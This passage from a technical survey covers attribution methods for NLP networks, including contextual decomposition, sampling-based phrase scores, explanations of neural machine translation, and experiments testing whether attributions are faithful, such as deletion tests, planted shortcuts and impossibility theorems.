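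Singh and colleagues also extended CD to other kinds of network. The original rules worked poorly on deep image classifiers, so they changed two of them. At an activation function, the phrase now receives the value it would produce alone. Each bias is divided between the phrase's contribution and the contribution of everything else, in proportion to their size. In $\tanh(1 - 0.5)$, the term 1 then receives 0.762 instead of 0.843. The tree can be built with any method that can score a group of inputs, not only CD. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also describes a later method that works from the top down, splitting the text into ever smaller segments according to the interactions it detects.

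### Scores that do not depend on the context

In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) name two properties that the scores in such a tree should have. The first is non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores, because then every interaction would be zero. The second is context independence, which means that a phrase's score should stay the same when the words around it change. They argue for this from the definition of an interaction as the surplus that arises when two parts combine. Measuring that surplus requires a score for each part by itself. If the score of "interesting" already reflects the "not" before it, subtracting that score removes some of the effect that the interaction is supposed to capture.

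CD satisfies the first property but not the second, because its averages include the context. In the tanh example, the term 1 gets 0.843 when the rest of the sum is −0.5, 0.762 when it is 0, and 0.396 when it is 2. ACD's simpler activation rule avoids this, but the way ACD divides the biases makes the scores depend on the context again. If the phrase adds 3 to a sum, it gets three quarters of the bias when the context adds 1 and only one quarter when the context adds 9.

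Jin and colleagues instead average over many contexts. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", they replace the neighbouring words with alternatives sampled from a language model, and measure each time how much the output falls when they mask "very":

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}} \big[ s(\hat{x} \text{ with } p) - s(\hat{x} \text{ with } p \text{ masked}) \big]$$

where $s$ is the logit and $\hat{x}$ a text with sampled neighbours. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this formula directly and works with any network. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps CD's two accounts but averages over sampled contexts at each activation function. If the sampled values for the rest of the sum in the tanh example were −0.5, 0 and 2, the term 1 would get 0.572 regardless of which of them occurred in the actual text.

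In their experiments, Jin and colleagues resampled ten neighbouring words 20 times per phrase, which means SOC needs 40 runs of the network for each one. The scores are only approximately independent of the context, because words farther away stay as they are and the language model generates replacements that fit the phrase and the remaining text.

The next table shows how well word scores correlated with linear weights, and phrase scores with human labels, on the Treebank. BERT is a transformer. The "phrase alone" baseline gives the network only the phrase and uses the output as the score.

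| Method | Words, LSTM | Phrases, LSTM | Phrases, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.408 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.489 |
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.307 |
| ACD | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.370 |
| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.602 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.663 |

For the LSTM, the sampling methods are barely better at scoring phrases than running the network on the phrase alone, which takes a single short pass. Their advantage is much larger for BERT. CD is slightly worse than occlusion at scoring individual words for the LSTM, whereas Murdoch and colleagues found it much better than leave-one-out on the same kind of test. The two groups trained different LSTMs and removed words in different ways, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on such details.

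Comparison with human phrase labels also favours context-independent scores, because the labels ignore the rest of the sentence too. The table can't show whether context independence makes an explanation more faithful, and there is a reason to doubt that it does for a single prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe the network's average behaviour and explain one text only when arranged in a tree. If a network usually treats "favorite" as praise but ignored it in a particular review, SOC would still tend to give the word a positive score.

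## Explaining a translation

A translation model makes a separate prediction for each target word, so the explanation of a whole translation is a table with one column per target word. For a 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation, the table contains 400 scores for source words and 190 for earlier target words. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each column, so integrated gradients with 300 steps would take 6,000 backward passes for this sentence.

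Most methods keep the earlier target words fixed while they explain the next one, which can hide indirect effects. Suppose a translation model has produced "in New" from "zai niuyue" and is about to add "York". If we occlude "niuyue" but leave "New" in place, the probability of "York" may barely fall, because "New" already makes it likely. The source word then gets a low score, even though the decoder would probably not have produced "New" without it.

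### Tracing translation errors

Ding and colleagues trained a GRU translator with attention on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs and used LRP, with the proportional rule for products, to trace its errors. For each target word, they started LRP from three hidden states instead of a logit: the context vector, the decoder's state and the target word's vector near the output. Comparing the results shows how each word's influence changes through the network.

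In a sentence meaning "my visit is to pray", attention correctly picks out "canbai" ("visit") when the decoder produces "visit". Relevance for the output vector also picks out the English word "my", which attention can't show because it covers only the source sentence. Unlike scores for a logit, these relevance values don't measure evidence for or against a target word, because each one is a sum over all coordinates of a vector, in which opposite contributions can cancel.

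One source sentence says that President Musharraf won votes of confidence in the senate and the house. The translation ended after "in the senate" and omitted the house. When the decoder produced the end-of-sentence marker, attention focused on "zhong", the untranslated source word. The attention weights alone would suggest that the model was about to translate that word. But in the relevance for the context vector, the source's end marker already had more relevance than "zhong", and at the output, an end marker and the English word "senate" had the most.

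The same translation contains an extra word, "democratic". Attention linked it to "xinren" ("confidence"), while relevance showed larger contributions from the end marker and from English words.

Another translation began "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". The words most relevant to the second "history" were the Chinese words for "Americans" and "history" and the English "the" just before it. Ding and colleagues conclude that repetition comes partly from the target words already produced, not only from misplaced attention.

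In a sentence about transatlantic relations, the translation model's output said that a key topic of the meeting "is to forge ahead". When the model produced "forge", its attention was focused on the Chinese word for "transatlantic", but relevance at the output was spread over several source and target words. Ding and colleagues say that the model is more likely to produce an unrelated word when many words have high relevance, but they give no figures. To use this as a warning sign, developers would need to know how often relevance is spread this way when the model produces a correct word.

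Relevance added less in a case where the translator dropped a negation. A clause meaning that there can be no talk of development became "we will talk about development". Attention and relevance both ranked the negation "bu" highest when the decoder produced "about". Ding and colleagues suspect that the preceding English words, "will talk", determined this word. A score for "about" alone can't settle this, because explaining why the translator produced "about" rather than a negation requires comparing the evidence for the two.

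Ding and colleagues selected all these cases from their test set. They do not report how many errors they examined or how often relevance showed something that attention did not. Nor did they change the suspected words to see whether the errors disappeared.

### Querying a translator from outside

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explain a translation system's output without using its internals. Their method, SOCRAT, gives the system many variants of a sentence and records which words of the original translation still appear in the output. It resembles LIME, but it generates new sentences instead of deleting words because the variants must be sentences the system can handle.

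A variational autoencoder, here a pair of recurrent networks, produces these variants. The first network turns a sentence into a region of a vector space, and the second turns points sampled from that region back into sentences. Points near the centre of the region give close variants, such as "Producers said they looked forward to his cities" for "Students said they looked forward to his class". Points farther away can give nonsense such as "What having they: visit to his language?"

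SOCRAT then fits a logistic regression for each word $y_j$ of the original translation, to predict whether that word appears in the translation $\tilde{y}$ of a variant $\tilde{x}$:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^\top \phi_x(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The vector $\phi_x(\tilde{x})$ has a 1 for every original source word that the variant still contains and a 0 for every one it lacks. The coefficient $\theta_{ij}$ measures how strongly source word $i$ is linked to target word $j$, and a Bayesian fit also estimates its uncertainty.

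The translator produces a whole new sentence for each variant, so the coefficients include indirect effects. For example, "niuyue" would also get credit for the "York" that follows "New", but the method can't give "New" its own score. The method also counts a target word as missing when the translator uses a synonym instead, so a source word can appear to cause a particular target word when it only affects the choice between two equivalent ones.

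In the last step, SOCRAT makes the result readable by grouping related words. It treats the source and target words as points in a graph, with the coefficients as the weights of the links between them. It then divides the graph so that the links between groups have little weight, taking the uncertainty of the links into account. A group might contain a source phrase and its translation. The explanation presents the groups with the weakest links to other groups first.

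Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SOCRAT on a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 English words, comparing its links with their own labels for 100 entries. They measured the alignment error rate, which is 0 for a perfect match and rises with missing and wrong links. SOCRAT's rate was only about ten percentage points higher than that of an alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. The variants in this test were other dictionary words with similar spelling, so the result supports the regression and the grouping but does not evaluate the autoencoder.

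The English–German experiment used 100 variants of each sentence to compare three translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a neural network with attention and a native German speaker. In the sentence about the students, SOCRAT found mostly the same two groups of words for all three. The links were stronger for the human, perhaps because the human translated each variant with the others in mind. For another sentence, the groups also agreed with the neural network's attention weights, but this is weak evidence given the doubts about attention.

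In their most convincing experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted a bias in the training data. They took about 6,000 French sentences with the informal "tu", put "However" at the start of their English translations, and added a million ordinary pairs without that word. A network trained on this mixture translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu". SOCRAT linked "However" to "tu" and to the verb form "peux", although these links have no linguistic justification. When they removed "However", the translation switched to the formal register, which confirmed the explanation.

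They then looked for real bias in Azure's English–French translations. The service tended to choose masculine forms for doctors, professors and talented people, and feminine forms for charming or compassionate dancers or nurses. SOCRAT found strong links from "charming" to "danseuse" (a female dancer) and from "doctor" to the masculine "ce" ("this"). The first link is more suspicious, because "ce" has to agree with "médecin", the French word for a doctor. Such links were much weaker in a plural sentence that required no choice of gender. These examples show where to look for bias, but not how common it is.

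### Agreement with word alignments

Translators and linguists have long marked which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Researchers can use these word alignments to test explanations on many sentences. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019) used them to compare attention with gradients. (This is not the Ding of the 2017 paper.) Ding and colleagues note that a decoder computes its attention weights before it selects a target word, so the weights are the same for every candidate, whereas a gradient can change with the candidate.

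They applied gradient times input to the probability of each target word. They also tried a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the embeddings 30 times and averages the scores. Smoothing can help where the gradient is close to zero at the exact input or changes rapidly nearby. The table gives error rates for German–English, with the networks forced to follow the human translation. It also includes an earlier method that averages the absolute values of the gradient, so its scores have no sign.

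| Alignment error rate in % (lower is better) | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 42.8 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Absolute gradient | 41.0 | 39.0 | 51.1 |
| Absolute gradient, smoothed | 39.4 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 47.5 | 33.1 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 31.4 | 27.3 | 36.4 |

Without smoothing, gradient times input was worse than attention for the LSTM and much worse for the transformer. With smoothing, it beat attention on all three networks. The amount of noise was chosen using the transformer and 30 of the test sentences, so the transformer's smoothed result may be slightly too good. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way raised their error rate on the LSTM to 47.3%, so noise alone does not explain the improvement. For comparison, two dedicated alignment programs, fast-align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4%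 and 21.0%.

Unsigned scores can produce false alignments. In one German sentence, "nur" ("only") had a high absolute score for the English word "should", although the human translation left "nur" out. Its signed score was strongly negative, so the signed method didn't align the two words.

Forcing a network to follow a human translation can mean explaining words to which it assigns low probability. When the LSTM produced its own translations, smoothed gradient times input had an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 33.6% for attention. But no one had aligned these translations by hand, so the reference alignments came from automatic programs, which also make errors.

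A low error rate mainly shows that an explanation is plausible, because people align "York" with "niuyue" and not with "New", even if the decoder relied heavily on "New". An error can come from the translation model, the explanation or an ambiguous alignment, and Ding, Xu and Koehn could not tell which was responsible. They advise against using alignment as a benchmark and suggest tasks with a clearer answer, such as matching verbs with their subjects.

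### Importance for the whole translation

Another approach removes supposedly important source words and measures how much the translation deteriorates. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero vectors and 300 steps. They scored each source word by adding up its contributions to all the target words, then replaced the highest-scoring words with zeros and measured the fall in the BLEU score.

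In Chinese–English translation, masking the five highest-scoring words reduced BLEU by 64% for a recurrent network with attention and by 55% for a transformer. For both networks, masking words selected by integrated gradients reduced BLEU more than masking words selected by attention. For the transformer, the reduction was about one BLEU point larger than with attention and more than four points larger than with randomly chosen words.

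He et al. also tried scoring each word by the fall in BLEU when they masked it alone. On the transformer, this worked better than integrated gradients for choosing one word to mask, but worse for choosing two or more. Scoring words by BLEU also requires a human reference translation, which is rarely available when someone wants to explain the translation of a new sentence.

They then used the scores to look for omitted words, the kind of error in the Musharraf sentence. Annotators checked 500 Chinese sentences that the transformer had translated, and found that 178 of the sentences contained a total of 553 words with missing or incomplete translations. If such words contribute little to the output, they should have low scores. When He and colleagues flagged the 15% of words with the lowest scores, integrated gradients reached an F1 score of 0.342, compared with 0.192 for masking single words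 and 0.119 for attention. That is too low for automatic correction, but the flagged words could help a person decide what to check. They did not repeat this test on the recurrent translator.

Adding up a source word's contributions to all target words also lets positive and negative contributions cancel. Source words that correspond to several target words tend to get high totals. In the Chinese–English test, such words made up 8.7% of the source words but received 14.6% of the importance.

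### Predicting the translator's choices

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted a test that covers every target word. Human alignments leave some words unaligned, such as "as a result of" where the Chinese sentence has no equivalent. In their three test sets, 5% to 9% of target words had no counterpart, so alignment error rates did not cover them.

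Their test asks whether the words that an explanation selects are enough to predict the translator's next word. At every step, the explanation method $\phi$ selects the $k$ highest-scoring source words and the $k$ highest-scoring earlier target words. Li and colleagues then train a second network $Q$, the proxy, to predict the translator's choice $f(c_t)$ from this selection $W_\phi^k(c_t)$ alone, where $c_t$ is the full context:

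$$\min_{Q} \min_{\theta} \; -\mathbb{E}_{c_t} \Big[ \log Q\big(f(c_t) \mid W_\phi^k(c_t); \theta\big) \Big]$$

The proxy's weights are $\theta$. Since nobody can try every possible network, they used three types and kept the best result, which they report as perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 6 means the proxy is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely words. The next table gives the results for German–English with one source word and one target word per step. The vocabulary had 8,876 entries.

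| Perplexity of the proxy (lower is better) | LSTM translator | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Absolute gradient | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Attention | not applicable | 13.8 |
| Gradient times input | 154.9 | 119.5 |

Attention has no result for the LSTM translator because it assigns no weights to target words. Gradient times input did very badly on both networks, but Li and colleagues tested it without the smoothing that had greatly improved its alignments. For the transformer, the four methods ranked in the same order on their other five datasets.

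Training a new proxy was important. When they instead masked all the unselected words and ran the original LSTM translator, the perplexity for occlusion rose from 6.5 to 54.2. The translator had never learned to work with just one source word and one target word, so the higher perplexity was weak evidence about which words it had relied on.

Explanation methods can rank differently on fidelity and alignment. For a transformer on a large Chinese–English dataset, attention had a lower alignment error rate than the absolute gradient (42.1% compared with 49.3%) but a higher perplexity (27.3 compared with 16.5). Occlusion did best on both measures.

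A low perplexity still doesn't prove that the translator used the selected words. The proxy can learn to predict a target word from any word that usually occurs with it. The explanation method is also given the translator's chosen word before it makes its selection, so the selection could in principle reveal the answer, as the highlighted punctuation did in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

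### Tools for newer translators

Much of the later work deals only with transformers. In *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) hold the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, which makes the rest of the network linear for a given sentence. They can then divide its output among the input words, much as Zimerman and colleagues did for Mamba.

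For an English–German transformer, researchers deleted the four highest-scoring input tokens and measured the average drop in probability across the output words of the translation.

| Method | Fall in probability (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 30.4 | 0.6 |
| LRP | 59.9 | 122.3 |
| Linear decomposition | 68.0 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 108.5 |
| LIME | 68.7 | 9.9 |
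| Omission of single words | 68.8 | 21.2 |

Four of the methods performed almost equally well but differed greatly in speed. Yang and colleagues point out that LIME and omission closely resemble the test, which may explain their slight lead.

Researchers no longer have to program the common methods themselves. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python library that scores source words and earlier target words for each step of a translation. Its methods include gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and attention, and it works with translation and language models from the widely used Transformers library. The release described in the paper includes neither LRP nor contextual decomposition.

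Inseq can also explain the difference in probability between two candidate words, an approach Yin and Neubig introduced in 2022. A researcher could use this to examine which words favoured "about" over "not" in the case of the lost negation. Sarti and colleagues used a similar comparison on a transformer that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn" ("his"). The English word "teacher" scored only 0.03 for this pronoun, while "leraar", the Dutch word for a male teacher that the network had just produced, scored 0.13. In a version with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and the correct pronoun "haar", the noun's score for the pronoun was 0.18 higher. Sarti and colleagues treat the comparison as a way to form hypotheses about the error, not as proof of its cause.

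They also counted biased choices, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had not done. A Turkish–English transformer translated 49 sentences of the form "O bir ...", in which the pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", followed by an occupation. It chose "she" in only five. Scores for the occupation word tended to be higher for occupations with an uneven share of men and women in US labour statistics. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.25 for gradients and 0.22 for gradient times input. For integrated gradients it was only 0.09 and not statistically significant, so a researcher who had tried only that method would have missed the pattern.

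Fewer of these studies cover recurrent translation models, but *LaTIM* extended the comparison with human alignments to Mamba models. For any architecture, software makes explanations easier to produce but not more reliable. Sarti and colleagues warn that the Inseq toolkit doesn't measure whether its scores are faithful or plausible, and that nobody should use its explanations in high-risk settings or show them to end-users.

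## Testing whether attributions are faithful

There are no known correct attribution scores for a trained network to compare a method's scores against, so researchers test the methods indirectly. Some train networks on tasks where they know which inputs matter, and others remove the words that a method scores as important and measure how the output changes. Each test relies on its own assumptions, and a method that does well on one can do badly on another.

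### Networks that add and subtract

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each step is a pair of numbers. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the first number is one of the two to add or subtract, and the second is 0. At all other steps, the first number is 0 and the second is a random value that the network has to ignore. For each task, they trained 50 networks on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, then explained the outputs for 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, on which the networks made almost no errors.

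The task determines the correct scores, which are $n_a$ and $n_b$ for the sum $n_a + n_b$, and $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for the difference $n_a - n_b$. The scores at step $b$ should therefore have a correlation of 1 with $n_b$ in addition and −1 in subtraction.

Gradient times input, occlusion, CD and LRP with the signal-take-all rule all reached correlations above 0.999 on addition. The other three LRP rules failed even on this task, and the best of them, the half rule, reached 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second.

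Subtraction was harder. Gradient times input still had correlations of 0.979 for the first number and −0.988 for the second, and signal-take-all had 0.985 and −0.993. Occlusion had 0.990 but only −0.690, and just 25% of its total score fell on the two steps that mattered. CD had −0.259 and −0.500, so the sign for the first number was wrong on average.

A network can add numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract it has to store which came first, and it uses its gates for this. Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates cause CD's errors. According to them, occlusion fails because every training sequence contained two numbers, and the network may produce an arbitrary output when given only one. The occlusion scores still accurately measure how the output changed when a number was set to zero, but they poorly explain how the network subtracts when both numbers are present.

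The task also suits gradient times input because the output is linear in the inputs. If the output is $n_a - n_b$, the gradient is 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, and multiplying by the inputs gives exactly the right scores. A sentiment classifier is not linear, so Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes four LSTMs with weights set by hand, which fixes each network's strategy in advance. Some keep a count, while others move between a fixed set of states. The networks perfectly solve simple classification tasks on artificial languages, but all five attribution methods tested produced wrong heat maps. Attribution methods can therefore give wrong explanations even when a network is simple and makes no errors. The result doesn't show how often the methods fail on real classifiers, because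 hand-set weights may differ a good deal from trained ones.

### Removing the important words

If a word matters to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. Arras and colleagues tested this on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five classes. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to three words from each. They deleted the highest-scoring words first from sentences that the network had classified correctly, and measured how far accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, is 100.

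LRP with the signal-take-all rule scored 97, occlusion measured by the logit 96, and CD 92. Gradient times input scored 66 and the squared gradient 35. LRP scored 15 with the proportional rule and did no better than chance with the other two rules.

Occlusion sets the top of this scale because it works almost the same way as the test, by removing words and recording what changes. Its high score is therefore close to guaranteed and is weak evidence of faithfulness. LRP's score of 97 is better evidence because LRP never runs the network on an altered sentence.

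For sentences that the network had classified wrongly, Arras and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring words first. These should be the words that count against the correct class, so deleting them should raise accuracy. LRP scored 49 on the same kind of scale, logit-based occlusion 50, CD 36 and gradient times input 31. The two versions of occlusion differ because the logit-based one ignores a word's effect on the other classes. If a word raises the logit of "negative" and leaves that of "positive" unchanged, its logit score for "positive" is 0, but deleting it may be enough to make the network predict "positive".

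The squared gradient scored −18, worse than random deletion. Arras and colleagues found the same in 2017 on the same network. A word with a low squared gradient usually has no influence, such as "the", so deleting it does not correct a wrong prediction.

Deletion tests have the same weakness as occlusion and LIME, because they also produce texts nobody would write. Du and colleagues found that removing an irrelevant word sometimes caused a large fall in probability, apparently because it broke the grammar, so they deleted whole clauses when they tested REAT.

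### REAT's own tests

Du and colleagues found 142 texts in the Treebank in which "but" joins two statements. For each text, they added up the word scores on each side, deleted the side with the higher total and recorded how far the probability of the target class fell. REAT produced the largest average fall on all three networks. On the GRU it was 0.311, compared with 0.301 for the next-best method, gradient times input. On the LSTM it was 0.318, compared with 0.253 for integrated gradients, and on the bidirectional GRU it was 0.196, compared with 0.178 for gradient times input.

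Every text has only two sides, so two methods can differ only in which side they choose. On the GRU, REAT's average lead of 0.010 adds up to 1.42 across the 142 texts. Choosing the other side can change one text's result by almost 1, so as few as two texts could account for the lead. On the LSTM, the lead adds up to about 9.2 and must come from at least ten texts, so it is more convincing. Du and colleagues report no margins of error.

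Their other test used published lists of positive and negative words. They selected 78 Treebank texts and 99 Yelp reviews that contain an adjective of each kind, such as "It is ridiculous, of course but it is also refreshing". A method passes on a text if, for the positive class, it scores the positive word higher than the negative one. REAT passed on 84% to 93% of the texts, depending on the network and dataset, and had the best or joint best result in five of six comparisons. On the Treebank, though, REAT's lead over gradient times input on the GRU was 1.3 percentage points, or one text.

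This test measures plausibility. If a network had wrongly learned to treat "refreshing" as a complaint, a faithful method would fail it. The comparison is also unfair to the plain gradient, one of the baselines, because Du and colleagues reduced each word's gradient to its length, which has no sign. The plain gradient passed on only 27% to 58% of the texts. Integrated gradients did about as badly, with 33% to 59%, which would be expected if the researchers reduced its vectors to lengths too, but it is unclear from their description whether they did.

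Du and colleagues compared REAT with three gradient methods, LIME and the naive split, but not with LRP or CD. LRP and CD were the best methods apart from occlusion in the deletion test of Arras and colleagues.

### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues wanted tests that leave the grammar of each sentence intact. In one, they shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify the hybrid documents. They did this with Yelp reviews and with posts from 20 newsgroups. If the network assigns a document to electronics, the word that the attribution method scores highest for that class should come from a sentence posted in an electronics newsgroup. A random choice of word is right about 70% of the time on Yelp, which has two classes, and about 20% of the time on the newsgroups, so the newsgroups are the more informative test.

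On an LSTM trained on the newsgroups, LRP was right for 79% of the documents, gradient times input for 59%, and occlusion of single words for 60%. Integrated gradients was right for only 60%, which surprised Poerner and colleagues, who had expected it to overcome the saturation of the cell state. Their own variant of LIME did best, with 83%. It runs the network on passages of one to six consecutive words instead of deleting random words.

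The other test measures whether a method can detect long-distance dependencies. A network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the highest-scoring word should be the subject, "link", not "editor". On the LSTM, LRP and occlusion both found the subject in 86% of correctly predicted sentences. The LIME variant found it in 67%, hardly more often than a rule that always picks the word just before the verb (66%). The variant uses passages of at most six words, so it can't detect longer dependencies.

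Poerner and colleagues also looked at wrong predictions, which researchers most need to understand. When a network wrongly predicted a plural verb, they expected the highest score to fall on a plural noun. No method did this in more than 63% of such cases on any of the four recurrent networks. However, words that are not nouns can also be good clues to a plural, such as "few" in "few if any events in history are". The hybrid documents have a similar flaw, because a favourable review can contain a complaint. Poerner and colleagues argue that such exceptions lower the absolute figures without making the comparison between methods unfair.

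The results of Poerner and colleagues also fill the gap in the evaluation of REAT. A year before REAT appeared, they adapted Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition to GRUs, with a formula that gives the same scores as REAT. On GRUs it was right for 79% of the Yelp documents, 75% of the newsgroup documents and 84% of the verbs, compared with 92%, 82% and 90% for LRP. Poerner and colleagues suggest that GRUs often reorganise their memory abruptly, and that a formula based only on the additive path through the network doesn't capture this. They therefore advise against the decomposition method.

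They also used a human benchmark, in which an annotator had marked the relevant words in newsgroup posts, but gave it less weight because a network may rely on words that a person wouldn't mark. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the whole collection, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a network has probably learned it as a sign of electronics. LRP marked it as relevant in one post, but the annotator did not.

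### Removing words and retraining

In tests on images, Hooker and colleagues trained a new network on the altered data so that gaps in the input would not confuse it. If the removed information mattered, this network should do worse than one trained on data with random gaps.

This can fail when a text is redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a network may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful method will then mark only that word. Once "great" is removed, a new network can use "liked" and classify the text just as well, so the method looks unfaithful. To solve this, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, mask the top 10% of words, train a new network, compute new scores with it, mask another 10%, and continue until no words are left. In the example, the second network's scores would single out "liked".

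They summarise the result in one number, which is 0 if masking words by importance hurts performance no more than masking them at random, and 100 if performance immediately drops to what it is with every word masked. They tested the LSTMs with attention from Jain and Wallace's experiments, training each one five times.

The ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the task. On the Treebank, integrated gradients scored 37.8, gradient times input 28.0, attention 15.7 and the length of the gradient 7.6. The order was almost reversed on the diabetes records, where attention scored 66.5, the length of the gradient 57.4, gradient times input 33.7 and integrated gradients 11.4. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored −10.7 and −13.9, worse than random masking. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as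 much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile.

Attention was among the best methods on every dataset except the Treebank, a better record than the earlier dispute would suggest. This may be partly due to a flaw that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. They compute attributions for the correct label of each text, so a signed method masks "bad" in negative reviews and leaves it in positive ones. The new network can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive, which makes the method look less faithful than it is. Leakage probably affects signed scores more than attention weights, which are the same for every class.

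The test also can't assess an explanation of one particular network, because each round of masking requires training a new one. It shows whether a method, applied to a given architecture and task, finds words that carry information about the class. This is close to what Wiegreffe and Pinter measured when they transferred attention weights to a simpler classifier. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes masked texts when the model is first trained on the task, so it can be tested on masked texts without retraining. The method is for transformers pretrained on masked text, but training an LSTM on partly masked reviews would follow the same idea.

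### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, combine real text with a known answer. They add artificial examples to a real dataset, each a copy of an ordinary text with one or two invented tokens inserted, and let those tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of rule:

- **A single token** decides the class by itself.
- **A token in context** decides the class only if another special token is also present.
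- **An ordered pair** decides the class by which of two tokens comes first.

They then checked that the networks had learned the rule. On texts where only the inserted tokens predict the label, their bidirectional LSTMs were right at least 99.8% of the time, while LSTMs trained on the original data were right half the time. A faithful method should therefore rank the inserted tokens highest.

For the single-token rule, gradient times input ranked the right token first in every case on film reviews from the Treebank and IMDb and on a set of toxic comments. For the rule with a token in context, it found only 76%, 35% and 68% of the tokens on the three datasets. The context token favours neither class by itself, so its score depends on how the method divides the effect of the interaction between the two tokens, which may explain the drop. On the same task, LIME with 3,000 altered texts found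 84%, 66% and 85%. Ranking tokens by the length of their gradient found about half of them for both two-token rules.

On the transformer BERT, the order was reversed. The length of the gradient found 99% or more of the tokens on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and gradient times input found between 29% and 59%. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. Developers can't choose a method for an LSTM based on results for a transformer.

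Small implementation choices also affected the results. Computing integrated gradients on an LSTM from the probability instead of the logit lowered its result for a single token on IMDb from 99% to 78%. All these figures come from one trained network per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Madsen and colleagues consider the approach the most valid of those they reviewed, but note that a network may behave quite differently on a text with a planted token than on an ordinary one.

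### What a sum of scores can't reveal

Some attribution failures don't depend on which test is used. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer from a score what would happen if the input changed slightly. They consider methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that whenever the inputs contribute to the output separately, each input gets the score it would have had alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

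Completeness doesn't ensure that a score shows how a small change in the input would affect the output. For example, the one-input networks $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in each case. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1, so increasing the input slightly raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The gradient shows this difference, but the score doesn't. A score of 0 is no more reliable, since $x^2 - x$ gets 0 at the same point although its slope there is 1. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many inputs.

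Bilodeau and colleagues treat the question as a statistical test. A user who ignores the scores and answers "rising" with probability $p$ is right about a rising function with probability $p$ and about a falling one with probability $1 - p$, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The researchers prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total for every model in a sufficiently rich class, and they say such classes include ordinary neural networks. This result concerns the worst case, but they also report failures on average in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images.

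The theorems concern small changes to continuous inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, but users seldom ask what would happen if a word's embedding shifted slightly. Even so, people often draw the kind of inference that the theorems show to be mistaken. In one clinical study, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain criteria for admitting patients to a trial had no effect on the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide what they want to know, then run the model on the relevant changed inputs. For example, someone who wants to know how a text classifier would respond without the word "tedious" can remove the word and run the classifier again.

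*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that carry overlapping information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If one classifier relies on "dull" and an equally good one relies on "tedious", a stable ranking, which stays the same for both, must be wrong about at least one of them.

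### When methods disagree

Developers often notice a problem before they run any test, because two methods give different scores for the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the word "eastwood" scores highest by the length of the gradient, lowest by gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer could learn little from these scores about whether the model had linked the name to a sentiment. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods often disagreed, with median rank correlations below 0.5.

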